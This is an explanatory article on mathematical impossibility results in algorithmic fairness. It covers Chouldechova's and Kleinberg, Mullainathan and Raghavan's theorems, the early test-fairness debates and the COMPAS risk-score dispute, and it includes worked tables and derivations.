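# Formal proofs about algorithmic fairness: their axioms, their results and their use in policy

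## What a proof about algorithmic fairness assumes and shows

Algorithmic fairness is the study, mostly in computer science and law, of whether the scores and decisions of computer systems treat groups of people fairly. Banks use such systems on loan applicants, employers use them on job candidates, and courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime if released before trial. In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) gathered 1,570 papers, many of which propose a method for reducing bias.

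Some researchers use proofs to study algorithmic fairness. They write down conditions that a fair score or decision should meet, add assumptions about the population, and derive what is possible. The best-known results show that several attractive conditions cannot all hold at once. A valid proof establishes what follows from its conditions and assumptions, but not whether the conditions capture fairness or whether the assumptions are true of a particular court or bank. Much of the disagreement about what these theorems mean for policy is about those two questions.

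### The common setting

Most of the proofs share one set-up. Each person has features, X, such as age and criminal record, and belongs to a group, G, defined by a characteristic such as race or sex. Each person also has an outcome, Y, which is the yes-or-no fact that the system tries to predict, as recorded in the data. For a defendant, this might be rearrest within two years. From the features, the system computes a score, S, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of a positive outcome. "Positive" means only that the predicted event happens, even if it is bad for the person. A rule or an official then turns the score into a decision, D, in the simplest case by flagging everyone above a cutoff.

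*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) makes a typical set of assumptions. Its procedure sorts people into bins by their features and gives each bin a score. The procedure cannot distinguish two people with the same features, even if police later arrest one and not the other. The paper also assumes that the procedure has the true share of positive outcomes for every combination of features. No real system has this information, but the assumption is deliberately generous, because if a system with the exact odds cannot meet a set of conditions, a system that has to estimate the odds cannot either.

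*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that unfairness comes from the decision about how to use a prediction, not from the prediction itself. Given the same high risk score for missing a hearing, a court could detain a defendant, or send a text-message reminder and help with transport. Some fairness criteria apply to the score alone, while others apply only once someone has set a cutoff.

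### The criteria, from one table of counts

In this invented example, a county tests a risk score on 160 past defendants. It released all of them, so it knows which ones police arrested again within two years. The score takes only two values, and the proposed rule would flag for detention everyone who scores 0.75.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.75 (flagged), rearrested | 30 | 15 |
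| Score 0.75 (flagged), not rearrested | 10 | 5 |
| Score 0.25 (not flagged), rearrested | 10 | 15 |
| Score 0.25 (not flagged), not rearrested | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |

The *base rate*, which some papers call prevalence, is the share of a group with a positive outcome. It is 50% in group A (40 of 80) and 37.5% in group B (30 of 80).

*Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires the rule to flag the same share of each group. This rule flags 50% of group A and 25% of group B, so it fails.

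The *false positive rate* is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the rule flags. It is 25% in group A (10 of 40) and 10% in group B (5 of 50). The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the rule misses. It is 25% in group A (10 of 40) and 50% in group B (15 of 30). *Error-rate balance*, or equalized odds, requires each rate to be the same across groups, but here both rates differ.

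*Predictive parity* requires the share of flagged people who have a positive outcome to be equal across groups. It holds here because that share is 75% in both groups (30 of 40 in group A and 15 of 20 in group B). *Calibration within groups* requires that, in each group, a share s of the people with score s have a positive outcome. The score meets this requirement because, in both groups, 75% of people with a score of 0.75 have a positive outcome (the same counts as above), as do 25% of people with a score of 0.25 (10 of 40 in group A and 15 of 60 in group B).

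Predictive parity and calibration coincide in this table because all flagged people have the same score. If their scores varied, one property could hold without the other. For example, if the rule flagged people at both 0.6 and 0.9, and a larger share of one group's flagged people scored 0.9, a calibrated score would give that group a higher share of correct flags.

In symbols, the criteria compare these quantities between groups:

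- statistical parity: Pr(D = 1 | G)
- error-rate balance: Pr(D = 1 | Y, G), for each value of Y
- predictive parity: Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G)
- calibration: Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G), which must also equal s

Both sides of a dispute over the rule's fairness can cite correct figures from the table. A lawyer for group A can point out that, among people who were not rearrested, the rule was two and a half times as likely to flag a member of group A as a member of group B. The county can answer that flagged people in both groups had the same three-in-four chance of rearrest.

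No calibrated score can give two groups the same average score, a version of statistical parity, if their base rates differ. If a score is calibrated, a share s of the people in each group with score s have a positive outcome. Summing over all the scores shows that each group's average score equals its base rate (0.5 and 0.375 in the table), so equal averages require equal base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a version in which a score need only mean the same thing in both groups, whatever its numerical value. The argument doesn't depend on how the score is computed, so it applies to a human judge who states probabilities as well as to software.

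### Axioms, assumptions and values

The word "axiom" has two easily confused uses in this literature. In the first, an axiom is a requirement on a rule or a measure. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) uses several from the economics of inequality, including the transfer principle, which says that moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, must lower the measured unfairness. Someone who rejects this principle disagrees about what fairness is.

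An axiom can also be a belief about the world. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, use the term for "what you see is what you get", the view that recorded features closely match the traits a decision-maker cares about. A college makes this kind of assumption when it relies on a questionnaire to measure perseverance. The assumption may be false, but data can hardly refute it directly because the traits are unobservable.

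The transfer principle is a *fairness axiom*. "What you see is what you get" is a *modelling assumption*, a statement about the population, the data or people's behaviour that a proof takes as given. A policy conclusion also needs a *normative premise*, a judgment about what ought to be done. An argument that the county might hear shows how the parts fit together:

1. A fair rule has predictive parity.
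2. A fair rule has error-rate balance.
3. The two groups have different base rates, and any rule that the court could use will flag some people rightly and others wrongly.
4. Under those conditions, no rule has both predictive parity and error-rate balance.
5. A court that cannot have both should keep predictive parity, so that a flag carries the same information about every defendant.
6. The court should therefore adopt a rule with predictive parity and accept unequal error rates.

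Lines 1 and 2 are fairness axioms, line 3 is a modelling assumption, and line 4 is a theorem that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved. Together, these four lines imply that no rule available to the court is fair by both standards. A conclusion about what the court should do also requires line 5, the normative premise. If someone replaces line 5 with the judgment that people who would stay out of trouble should run the same risk of detention whatever their group, the same theorem supports the opposite policy.

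A critic can also challenge line 3. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that if police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the data will show that group as more criminal than it is. The recorded base rates would still differ, so the theorem would apply, but the error rates would count mistakes in predicting arrest rather than crime. Courts also have no rearrest data on the people they detained, which is why the invented county had to be one that released everyone.

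Mitchell and colleagues list three other assumptions that standard evaluations make implicitly when they count outcomes. The first is that each decision can be judged separately, although refusing a loan to one member of a family may affect whether another can repay. The second is that the same error harms everyone equally, although being refused a loan for a degree does not do the same harm as being refused one for a holiday. The third is that decisions can be judged as a single batch, which ignores how people change their behaviour in response to the rule.

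A decision-maker who accepts every assumption in a proof still has to make value judgments. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) notes that fairness usually requires departing from the rule that best serves the decision-maker's own goal. To decide how far to depart from that rule, a bank has to judge what a loan or a refusal is worth to applicants, which it can't learn from repayment data.

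### Kinds of result

Five kinds of result recur.

- An impossibility theorem shows that no rule meets a given set of axioms, except in listed special cases.
- A characterization identifies the rules or measures that meet a list of axioms, as when *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) marks out a family of measures by six of them.
- An optimality result finds the rule that does best by some stated goal, often under a fairness constraint.
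- A possibility result shows that some rule does meet the axioms, usually by constructing one.
- Verification proves that one particular program meets a criterion.

A possibility result can be true but have little practical use. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if two groups have equal base rates, giving everyone a score equal to the base rate satisfies all three of their conditions. This score is calibrated and treats the groups identically, but it doesn't help a judge tell one defendant from another.

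The main result of Matsui Smola and Smola is an impossibility theorem about criteria that compare the average of some function of people's features in two groups. Selection rates are of this kind, since a rule's yes-or-no output is a function of the features. They prove that if the two groups' features have different distributions, then even when every comparison on a finite checklist comes out equal, however long the list, some other comparison comes out unequal. This is because two different distributions must give different averages for some function, and that function cannot be on a list where all the averages are equal. They conclude that no finite checklist can certify that a model is fair. This conclusion also requires the premise that every such difference is unfair, which the mathematics does not supply. If height were among the features, a difference in average height between men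 and women would count as a violated criterion. The theorem is sound, but how much it matters depends on which differences one has reason to care about.

### Fair tests, 1966 to 1976

Psychologists studying educational and employment tests produced the first incompatibility proof in 1971. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the work to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which brought tests under public scrutiny. T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, proposed that a test is biased against a group if the common prediction line is consistently too high or too low for its members. Robert Thorndike objected that a test could pass this standard and still shut out a group with lower average scores, even if many of its members would have succeeded. He proposed selecting from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If flags in the county's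 table stand for admissions and rearrests for successes, group A gets 40 places for 40 potential successes and group B gets 20 for 30, which fails Thorndike's standard even though predictive parity holds.

Richard Darlington put the two proposals into one notation and proved that they conflict. Here r(GS) is the correlation between group and test score, r(GY) between group and later performance, and r(SY) between score and performance. Cleary's criterion becomes r(GS) = r(GY) / r(SY), and Thorndike's becomes r(GS) = r(GY). If both hold, then r(GY) = r(GY) / r(SY). This requires either r(GY) = 0, meaning performance is uncorrelated with group, or r(SY) = 1, meaning the test predicts performance perfectly.

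If r(GY) is 0.2 and r(SY) is 0.5, Cleary's criterion requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and score, Thorndike's requires 0.2, and statistical parity requires zero. Darlington also considered r(GS) = r(GY) × r(SY), a relative of error-rate balance, which requires 0.1. Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that these correlations match today's criteria exactly only when the variables are jointly normal, which is impossible with a yes-or-no outcome. Still, Darlington's two exceptions have close counterparts in perfect prediction and equal base rates, the exceptions in the theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved 45 years later.

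In *Bias in Selection* (1972), Nancy Cole showed how the conflict affected applicants by working through hypothetical admissions rounds with 100 places for 100 minority and 400 majority applicants. Cole proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in either group, a condition now called equal false negative rates. In one case, the same prediction line fitted both groups, but the minority group had lower averages on the test and in later performance. There, Cleary's approach admitted 4.5% of the minority applicants, Thorndike's 13.3% and Cole's 16.4%. Across all the cases, the success rate of those admitted changed little with the definition, and the largest drop between the most selective approach and Cole's was from 88% to 81%.

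By then the field had also distinguished between a test and its use. In *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, Flaugher (1973) remarked that a biased test could be used fairly and an unbiased test unfairly. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered error-rate balance, which requires both error rates to be equal across groups, but set it aside because they believed it requires equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify this as a mistake. For example, a rule that flags 75% of the positives and 25% of the negatives in each group has error-rate balance whatever the base rates are. Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to drop group criteria and instead maximize expected utility, with an explicit value on reducing disadvantage.

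Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness nearly stopped after that year. Several researchers had come to think that each definition reflected a set of values and that they could not use statistics to choose among the definitions. In a 2001 passage that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, Cole wrote, "There were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness." By 2016 a new generation was arguing over the same definitions because of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use.

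## Chouldechova's proof and the dispute over the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a risk tool that the company Northpointe sold to courts and corrections departments in the United States. Its scores draw on 137 questions about topics like friends' drug use and parents' time in jail, none of them about race. Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of committing another crime. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

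### Two readings of the same counts

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts, with every medium or high score treated as a flag.

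| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Among people with no new arrest, the tool flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica based its charge of bias mainly on these false positive and false negative rates.

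Northpointe rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*, relying on predictive parity. Among the defendants the tool flagged, 63% of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) were arrested again. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had passed off one kind of error as another. The reporters denied this in ProPublica's *Technical response to Northpointe*, but the complaint had some basis. A table in the original article has a row for people labelled higher risk who did not reoffend, with 23.5% for white defendants and 44.9% for Black defendants. A reader could easily take these as shares of the people labelled higher risk. Those shares are 41% for white defendants and 37% for Black defendants, which reverses the order of the groups.

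Three criminologists with no stake in COMPAS, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, defended its calibration in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found similar rearrest rates for white and Black defendants with the same label: 29% and 35% at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium, and 73% and 75% at high. They also objected that ProPublica had reduced a three-level score to two levels and had tested it on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed the scale for people on probation or parole. ProPublica answered that Northpointe advised agencies in its manual to give more attention to both medium and high scores. The disparity in false positives also remained when only high scores counted as flags, with rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

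In one of its replies, ProPublica wrongly concluded that a white defendant flagged with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant flagged with one. In its own data, 59% of flagged white defendants were rearrested, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. ProPublica had relied on the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is the share of future arrestees whom the tool flags divided by the false positive rate. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, but the chance of rearrest after a flag also depends on the group's base rate.

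### The identity

Chouldechova turned that dependence into a theorem. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from the four counts in a table like ProPublica's. Let TP be the number of flagged people with a positive outcome and FP the number of flagged people without one. Let FN be the number of people with a positive outcome whom the rule missed, and TN everyone else. The base rate is p, the share of flagged people with a positive outcome is PPV (positive predictive value), and the false positive and false negative rates are FPR and FNR. Three ratios follow from the definitions:

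- p/(1 − p) = (TP + FN)/(FP + TN), the base rate expressed as odds
- (1 − PPV)/PPV = FP/TP, the number of wrong flags for each right one
- 1 − FNR = TP/(TP + FN), the share of positives whom the rule catches

Multiply them together. TP + FN cancels, TP cancels, and what remains is FP/(FP + TN), which is the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The derivation uses no facts about crime, race or software, so it holds for any table in which the rule correctly flags at least one person and at least one person has a negative outcome. In the previous section's invented county, group A had a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 75% and a false negative rate of 25%, so its false positive rate must be 1 × 1/3 × 0.75, or 25%.

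If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the second and third factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates differ in the same ratio as their odds. Since the odds rise with the base rate, the impossibility theorem concludes that two such groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates.

A rule that never flags anyone wrongly can have both predictive parity and error-rate balance, because the middle factor is then zero for both groups. No court has such a rule, but it would not have to be a perfect predictor. It could catch only 30% of future arrestees in each group, provided it flagged nobody else.

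In Chouldechova's data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups:

- Black defendants: (0.51/0.49) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.7 ≈ 0.49
- White defendants: (0.39/0.61) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.7 ≈ 0.30

The tool therefore flags 49% of the Black defendants who are not arrested again, against 30% of the white defendants who are not. To lower the rate for Black defendants to 30% without changing the PPV, the tool would have to miss 57% of the Black defendants who are arrested again, up from 30%. Alternatively, it could keep the false negative rates equal and let the PPV for Black defendants rise to 71%, but then a flagged Black defendant would be more likely to be arrested again than a flagged white defendant.

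The conflict also appears when the error rates are held fixed. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018) begin with 1,000 hypothetical women on parole, half of whom fail, and a tool with both error rates at 40%. To represent men, they double the number of failures and keep the error rates the same. This change in the base rate alone lowers the share of failure predictions that are wrong from 40% for women to 25% for men.

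In the first version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) conflated predictive parity with calibration and wrote that a calibrated score must have equal positive predictive values across groups. The 2017 version corrects this. Kleinberg and colleagues proved the related theorem for calibrated scores.

### What the Broward data showed

Chouldechova used the 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file and tried every cutoff on the ten-point scale, counting scores above the cutoff as flags. COMPAS was approximately calibrated. It also had predictive parity, within sampling error, at cutoffs of 4 or higher. Its error rates differed between the groups across the range of cutoffs, including at 7, which some of ProPublica's critics had proposed.

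Chouldechova found considerable gaps in false positives between Black and white defendants even among people with few prior offences and among people charged only with misdemeanours, so defendants with long records do not account for the whole gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a score above 4 were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72.

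ProPublica's data file had an error that nobody reported for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates on which defendants had received their scores. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to the start of April 2016, so a two-year follow-up required a score from before April 2014. It had applied this limit only to people with no new arrest, which left 998 too many recidivists in the file. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the PPVs fall to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest. The pattern each side reported therefore still holds, although the gap in PPV grows from four points to six. The theorem still applies because the base rates still differ.

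### From error rates to penalties

Unequal error rates matter because of what officials do with a flag. Chouldechova's second result works this out for a very simple sentencing rule. The law allows a penalty between t_min and t_max, and a judge gives the maximum to everyone whom the tool flags and the minimum to everyone else. (The 2017 paper swaps the two penalties where it defines the rule, but has them the right way round in the proof.) For any set of defendants, the average penalty is then

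t_min + (t_max − t_min) × (share flagged)

Subtract one group's average from the other's and the first term disappears. Among people who do not reoffend, the share flagged is the false positive rate, so the gap between Black and white defendants is

(t_max − t_min) × (FPR of Black defendants − FPR of white defendants)

Among people who do reoffend, the share flagged is 1 − FNR, and the gap is

(t_max − t_min) × (FNR of white defendants − FNR of Black defendants)

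If the score decided between no jail and twelve months, then at ProPublica's error rates Black defendants would get an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants among those not arrested again, and 2.4 months more among those who were. Chouldechova ran a fuller version with sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines, and also tried a second rule in which the penalty rises step by step with the score. Under both rules, Black defendants received longer average sentences whether or not they were arrested again, except that there were too few cases to tell for the most serious class of charge.

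A score can affect a sentence, although judges do not sentence this mechanically. ProPublica described the case of Paul Zilly, who was convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. A Wisconsin judge remarked on how bad his COMPAS scores looked and sentenced him to two years in prison. When Zilly appealed, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said it would probably have been that length without COMPAS.

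Whether a higher false positive rate harms or benefits a group depends on how the score is used. Federal probation officers use a different tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which is meant to direct help and supervision towards high-risk people. If a flag leads to drug treatment instead of jail, then by the same algebra the group with more false positives gets more of the benefit.

### What the results assume

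Applying the theorem and the penalty result to a real court requires several modelling assumptions:

- Recorded rearrest stands for reoffending.
- Each group's base rate is fixed. Other proofs let base rates respond to policy.
- The criteria hold exactly. In practice "equal" means close, and Chouldechova showed that letting the two PPVs differ by even a small amount opens up a wide choice of error rates.
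- A single cutoff, the same for both groups, turns the score into a flag. The identity is true of any way of flagging people, but the Broward figures and the penalty calculations describe a common cutoff.

The most troublesome assumption is that rearrest measures reoffending. Chouldechova noted that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended without being caught. If, for example, 60% of each group reoffended, and police caught 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other, the recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%. These are the same as the rates in Broward County, although in this example both groups reoffended at the same rate. The theorem would therefore not apply to predictions of actual reoffending.

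Racial bias in arrest data seems to depend on the crime. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) cite ample evidence that racial minorities run a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. For violent crime, they examined nearly 3.5 million incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, largely because police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police put fewer resources into cases with Black victims, or that Black residents have less reason to cooperate with police. A score could therefore look fair as a predictor of rearrest but be unfair as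 a predictor of crime. The direction of the error could also change from one offence to another, and ProPublica's main outcome combines offences ranging from drug possession to violence.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) go further, writing that no evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, since reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. They conclude that errors in predicting rearrest are a bad measure of what is given up for fairness. This seems too strong for violent crime, where victims' reports do not depend on arrests and, according to Fogliato and colleagues, roughly match the arrest figures. It is more persuasive for the broad category of any new arrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also applied causal methods to the COMPAS data and found that race itself raised the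 scores, and that models of this type enlarged the bias already in the records. If they are right, the dispute is about more than which ratio to compare.

### "The gap follows from arithmetic, so the tool is not biased"

Flores and colleagues wrote that differences in rearrest rates "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias". One could combine this claim with Chouldechova's identity to argue that COMPAS is not biased, because the gap in false positives follows arithmetically from different base rates and equally reliable flags.

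The conclusion does not follow, because the identity is true of every table of counts, including tables that result from blatant discrimination. In the invented county, the rule flags 40 people in group A and 20 in group B, and three-quarters of the flags in each group are correct. If a clerk who favours group B throws away 12 of that group's 20 flags, and 6 of the remaining 8 are correct, predictive parity still holds at 75%. But group B's false positive rate drops from 10% to 4%, while group A's stays at 25%. The identity accounts for this wider gap as well as it did for the original one, even though the clerk's bias widened it.

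Nor does the arithmetic account for the size of the gap in Broward County. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Applying the identity to ProPublica's counts splits that ratio into three factors:

1.91 ≈ 1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38

The 1.63 comes from the base rates. The 0.85 reflects the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants, which narrows the gap. The 1.38 comes from the tool flagging 72% of the Black defendants who went on to a new arrest but only 52% of the white defendants who did. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the ratio of false positive rates would have been 1.63. Any tool with predictive parity and equal false negative rates will have some gap when base rates differ, but the difference in base rates does not account for the full gap here.

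The defenders' better argument starts from calibration and a common cutoff. If a score of 7 means about the same chance of rearrest for everyone, and the county treats everyone with a 7 alike, then it flags nobody because of race. Black defendants in Broward County had higher scores on average. If those scores are accurate, a common cutoff will generally flag more Black defendants, both among those who are later rearrested and among those who aren't, which would also explain the factor of 1.38. The clerk fails this test because he treated people with the same score differently according to their group. COMPAS comes close to passing it. Where Flores and colleagues found small differences, Black defendants had the higher rearrest rate at every risk level, so the scores, if anything, understated their chance of rearrest. To equalise the error rates, the county would have to set a higher cutoff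 for Black defendants than for white defendants. It would then detain one of two people with the same estimated risk and release the other because of race. Returning to judges' unaided predictions would not avoid the problem, since the identity applies to those too, and Flores and colleagues point to decades of studies in which statistical tools predicted better than professionals did.

This is a strong answer to the accusation that the software rates people as riskier because they are Black. It assumes that rearrest is a good enough measure of crime, which is doubtful for minor offences, and that predictive parity matters more than equal error rates, which is a normative premise. Chouldechova did not accept that premise in every case, and suggested that in some cases it may be better to let the PPVs differ. ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers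 say*, from December 2016, reports that when Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups, flags were right for 59% of the white defendants flagged and 69% of the Black defendants flagged.

That article draws the opposite conclusion from the same theorems, arguing that the way such tools are designed makes bias inevitable. The Wisconsin State Public Defender (2017), in a notice with the same title, presented the research as support for a racial-bias challenge to COMPAS. But if a gap in error rates proves bias because predictive parity makes it inevitable, then the gap between 59% and 69% also proves bias, because equal error rates make it just as inevitable. A group of Stanford researchers who had reached the same mathematical result wrote in The Washington Post (2016) that the disagreement came from an ethical question about what fairness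 means. Officials in Broward County told ProPublica that neither its investigation nor the proofs had led them to change how they used the scores.

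## Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's proof about calibrated scores

Chouldechova's theorem is about flags, so it applies only once someone has chosen a cutoff. The criminologists who defended COMPAS relied on calibration, which is a property of the scores themselves. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan of Cornell University and Sendhil Mullainathan of Harvard proved an impossibility theorem about scores. The proof uses only school algebra. Several later results reuse its main step, including a 2026 generalization by Daniel Matsui Smola and Alex Smola.

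### Three conditions on a score

The 2016 proof uses the model introduced earlier, in which a procedure sorts people into bins by their features and gives each bin a score. The procedure can use the true share of positive outcomes for every combination of features, or *feature vector*. It may split people with identical features at random, sending, say, 30% of them to one bin and 70% to another. One group may contain more people with long records than the other, but two people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome regardless of group.

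Kleinberg and colleagues impose three fairness axioms on the scores:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share v of the people in a bin with score v have a positive outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.

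Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that scores should be calibrated so that judges have no reason to read them differently for each group. A judge would have such a reason if they knew that a score of 0.6 went with a 70% chance of rearrest in one group and a 50% chance in the other. The researchers also argue for balance, because people who stay out of trouble in one group have done nothing to warrant higher scores than people who stay out of trouble in the other.

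Balance extends error-rate balance from flags to scores. When the only scores are 0 and 1, the average score of people with a negative outcome is the false positive rate, and the average score of people with a positive outcome is one minus the false negative rate. When scores can also fall between 0 and 1, two groups can have equal averages but different error rates at a given cutoff. Suppose everyone in group A who is not rearrested scored 0.3, while in group B half of such people scored 0 and half scored 0.6. Both averages are 0.3, but a court that detains everyone who scores above 0.5 would detain none of these people in group A and half of them in group B.

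The invented county's score is calibrated but fails both balance conditions. Among people who were not rearrested, the average score is 0.375 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Among people who were rearrested, it is 0.625 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

### The proof

Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, as the first section showed. A group of N people with base rate p therefore has a total score of Np, which is also its number of positives.

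Now count the same total another way. Let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y the average score of people with a positive outcome. The N(1 − p) negatives contribute N(1 − p)x, and the Np positives contribute Npy. The two counts must agree, so after dividing by N:

(1 − p)x + py = p

This holds for any calibrated score in any group. The balance conditions add that x and y are the same numbers in both groups, so a single pair (x, y) has to solve two equations, one for each base rate. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, they are:

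0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The equation for the base rate of 0.5 gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the other equation gives 0.8x + 0.2 − 0.2x = 0.2, so 0.6x = 0. Therefore x = 0 and y = 1.

The same result holds for any two different base rates. The equation rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If y is less than 1, dividing gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups and the right side is the group's odds, so the two groups would need equal odds, which is impossible when their base rates differ. So y must equal 1, and x must then be 0.

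Scores lie between 0 and 1, so if the negatives average 0, every negative scores 0, and if the positives average 1, every positive scores 1. The procedure cannot tell apart people with the same features, so it can assign these scores only if each feature vector belongs entirely to positives or entirely to negatives, which means that the features allow perfect prediction. The three conditions can hold together only in that case or when the base rates are equal.

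*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) presents the proof as a graph, with x on the horizontal axis and 1 − y on the vertical axis, so that both axes measure error. Every calibrated score for a group lies on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p, which is 1 for a base rate of 0.5 and 4 for a base rate of 0.2. The lines for two groups with different base rates meet only at the origin, where there are no errors. Improving a calibrated score moves it along its group's line towards the origin, which reduces both kinds of error.

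Chouldechova's theorem has a looser exception than this one, allowing a rule that flags 30% of future arrestees in each group and nobody else. Calibration rules this out because it also applies to the people who are not flagged. With 100 people in each group and base rates of 50% and 20%, the unflagged people include 35 future arrestees out of 85 in the first group and 14 out of 94 in the second. Their chances of rearrest would be 41% and 15%, so no single score for unflagged people could be right for both groups.

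### When the base rates are equal

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but a score can still fail them. Suppose half of each group will be rearrested. In group A the features are uninformative, so everyone has a 50% chance. In group B, half the people have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. A score equal to each person's true chance is calibrated, but the average score of people who are later rearrested is 0.5 in group A and 0.82 in group B.

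In this example, the only way to meet all three conditions is to give everybody a score of 0.5, which would require the court to ignore everything it knows about the individual members of group B. Calibration fixes group A's scores at 0.5, so group B's positives must also average 0.5. But if a calibrated score varies within a group, the group's positives average more than the group as a whole, so group B's scores can't vary.

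Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when base rates are equal, an informative score can meet all three conditions if and only if one informative calibrated score gives group A's positives at least as high an average as group B's, and another gives group B's positives at least as high an average as group A's. Choosing randomly between these two scores can then equalize the averages. The result is still less accurate than giving everyone their true probability, unless the true probabilities already meet the conditions.

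### How far the conditions have to fail

No real score meets any of these conditions exactly, so a court or regulator would want to know what happens when they hold approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if each condition holds to within a tolerance ε, measured as a proportion, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of the positives is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. The theorem's statement specifies only that such a function f exists and shrinks to zero as ε does, not how quickly it shrinks.

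A formula does appear inside the proof:

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

The theorem is very weak at realistic tolerances. At a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105, and at 5% it is about 0.32. If a regulator accepted differences of 5%, the theorem would therefore imply nothing about any two groups whose base rates are within 32 percentage points of each other. The base rates in Chouldechova's Broward County data, 51% and 39%, are 12 points apart, so the theorem would apply to them only if the conditions held to within about 1.2%.

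Matsui Smola and Smola supply a much more useful formula. Write x and y with a subscript for the group. For any calibrated score:

(p_A − p_B) × (x_A + 1 − y_A) = p_B(y_A − y_B) + (1 − p_B)(x_A − x_B)

The left side is the gap in base rates multiplied by the sum of group A's two average errors. The right side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps. In the invented county, the left side is 0.125 × 0.75 and the right side is 0.375 × 0.125 + 0.625 × 0.075, and both equal about 0.094.

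This gives the size of the conflict for an imperfect score. At base rates of 51% and 39%, suppose a calibrated score's average errors for Black defendants added up to 0.8. The weighted gap would then have to be 0.12 × 0.8, or about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The county could shrink the gap by predicting more accurately, but not by rearranging the scores at the same level of error. The county would have to decide whether a gap of 0.1 is tolerable.

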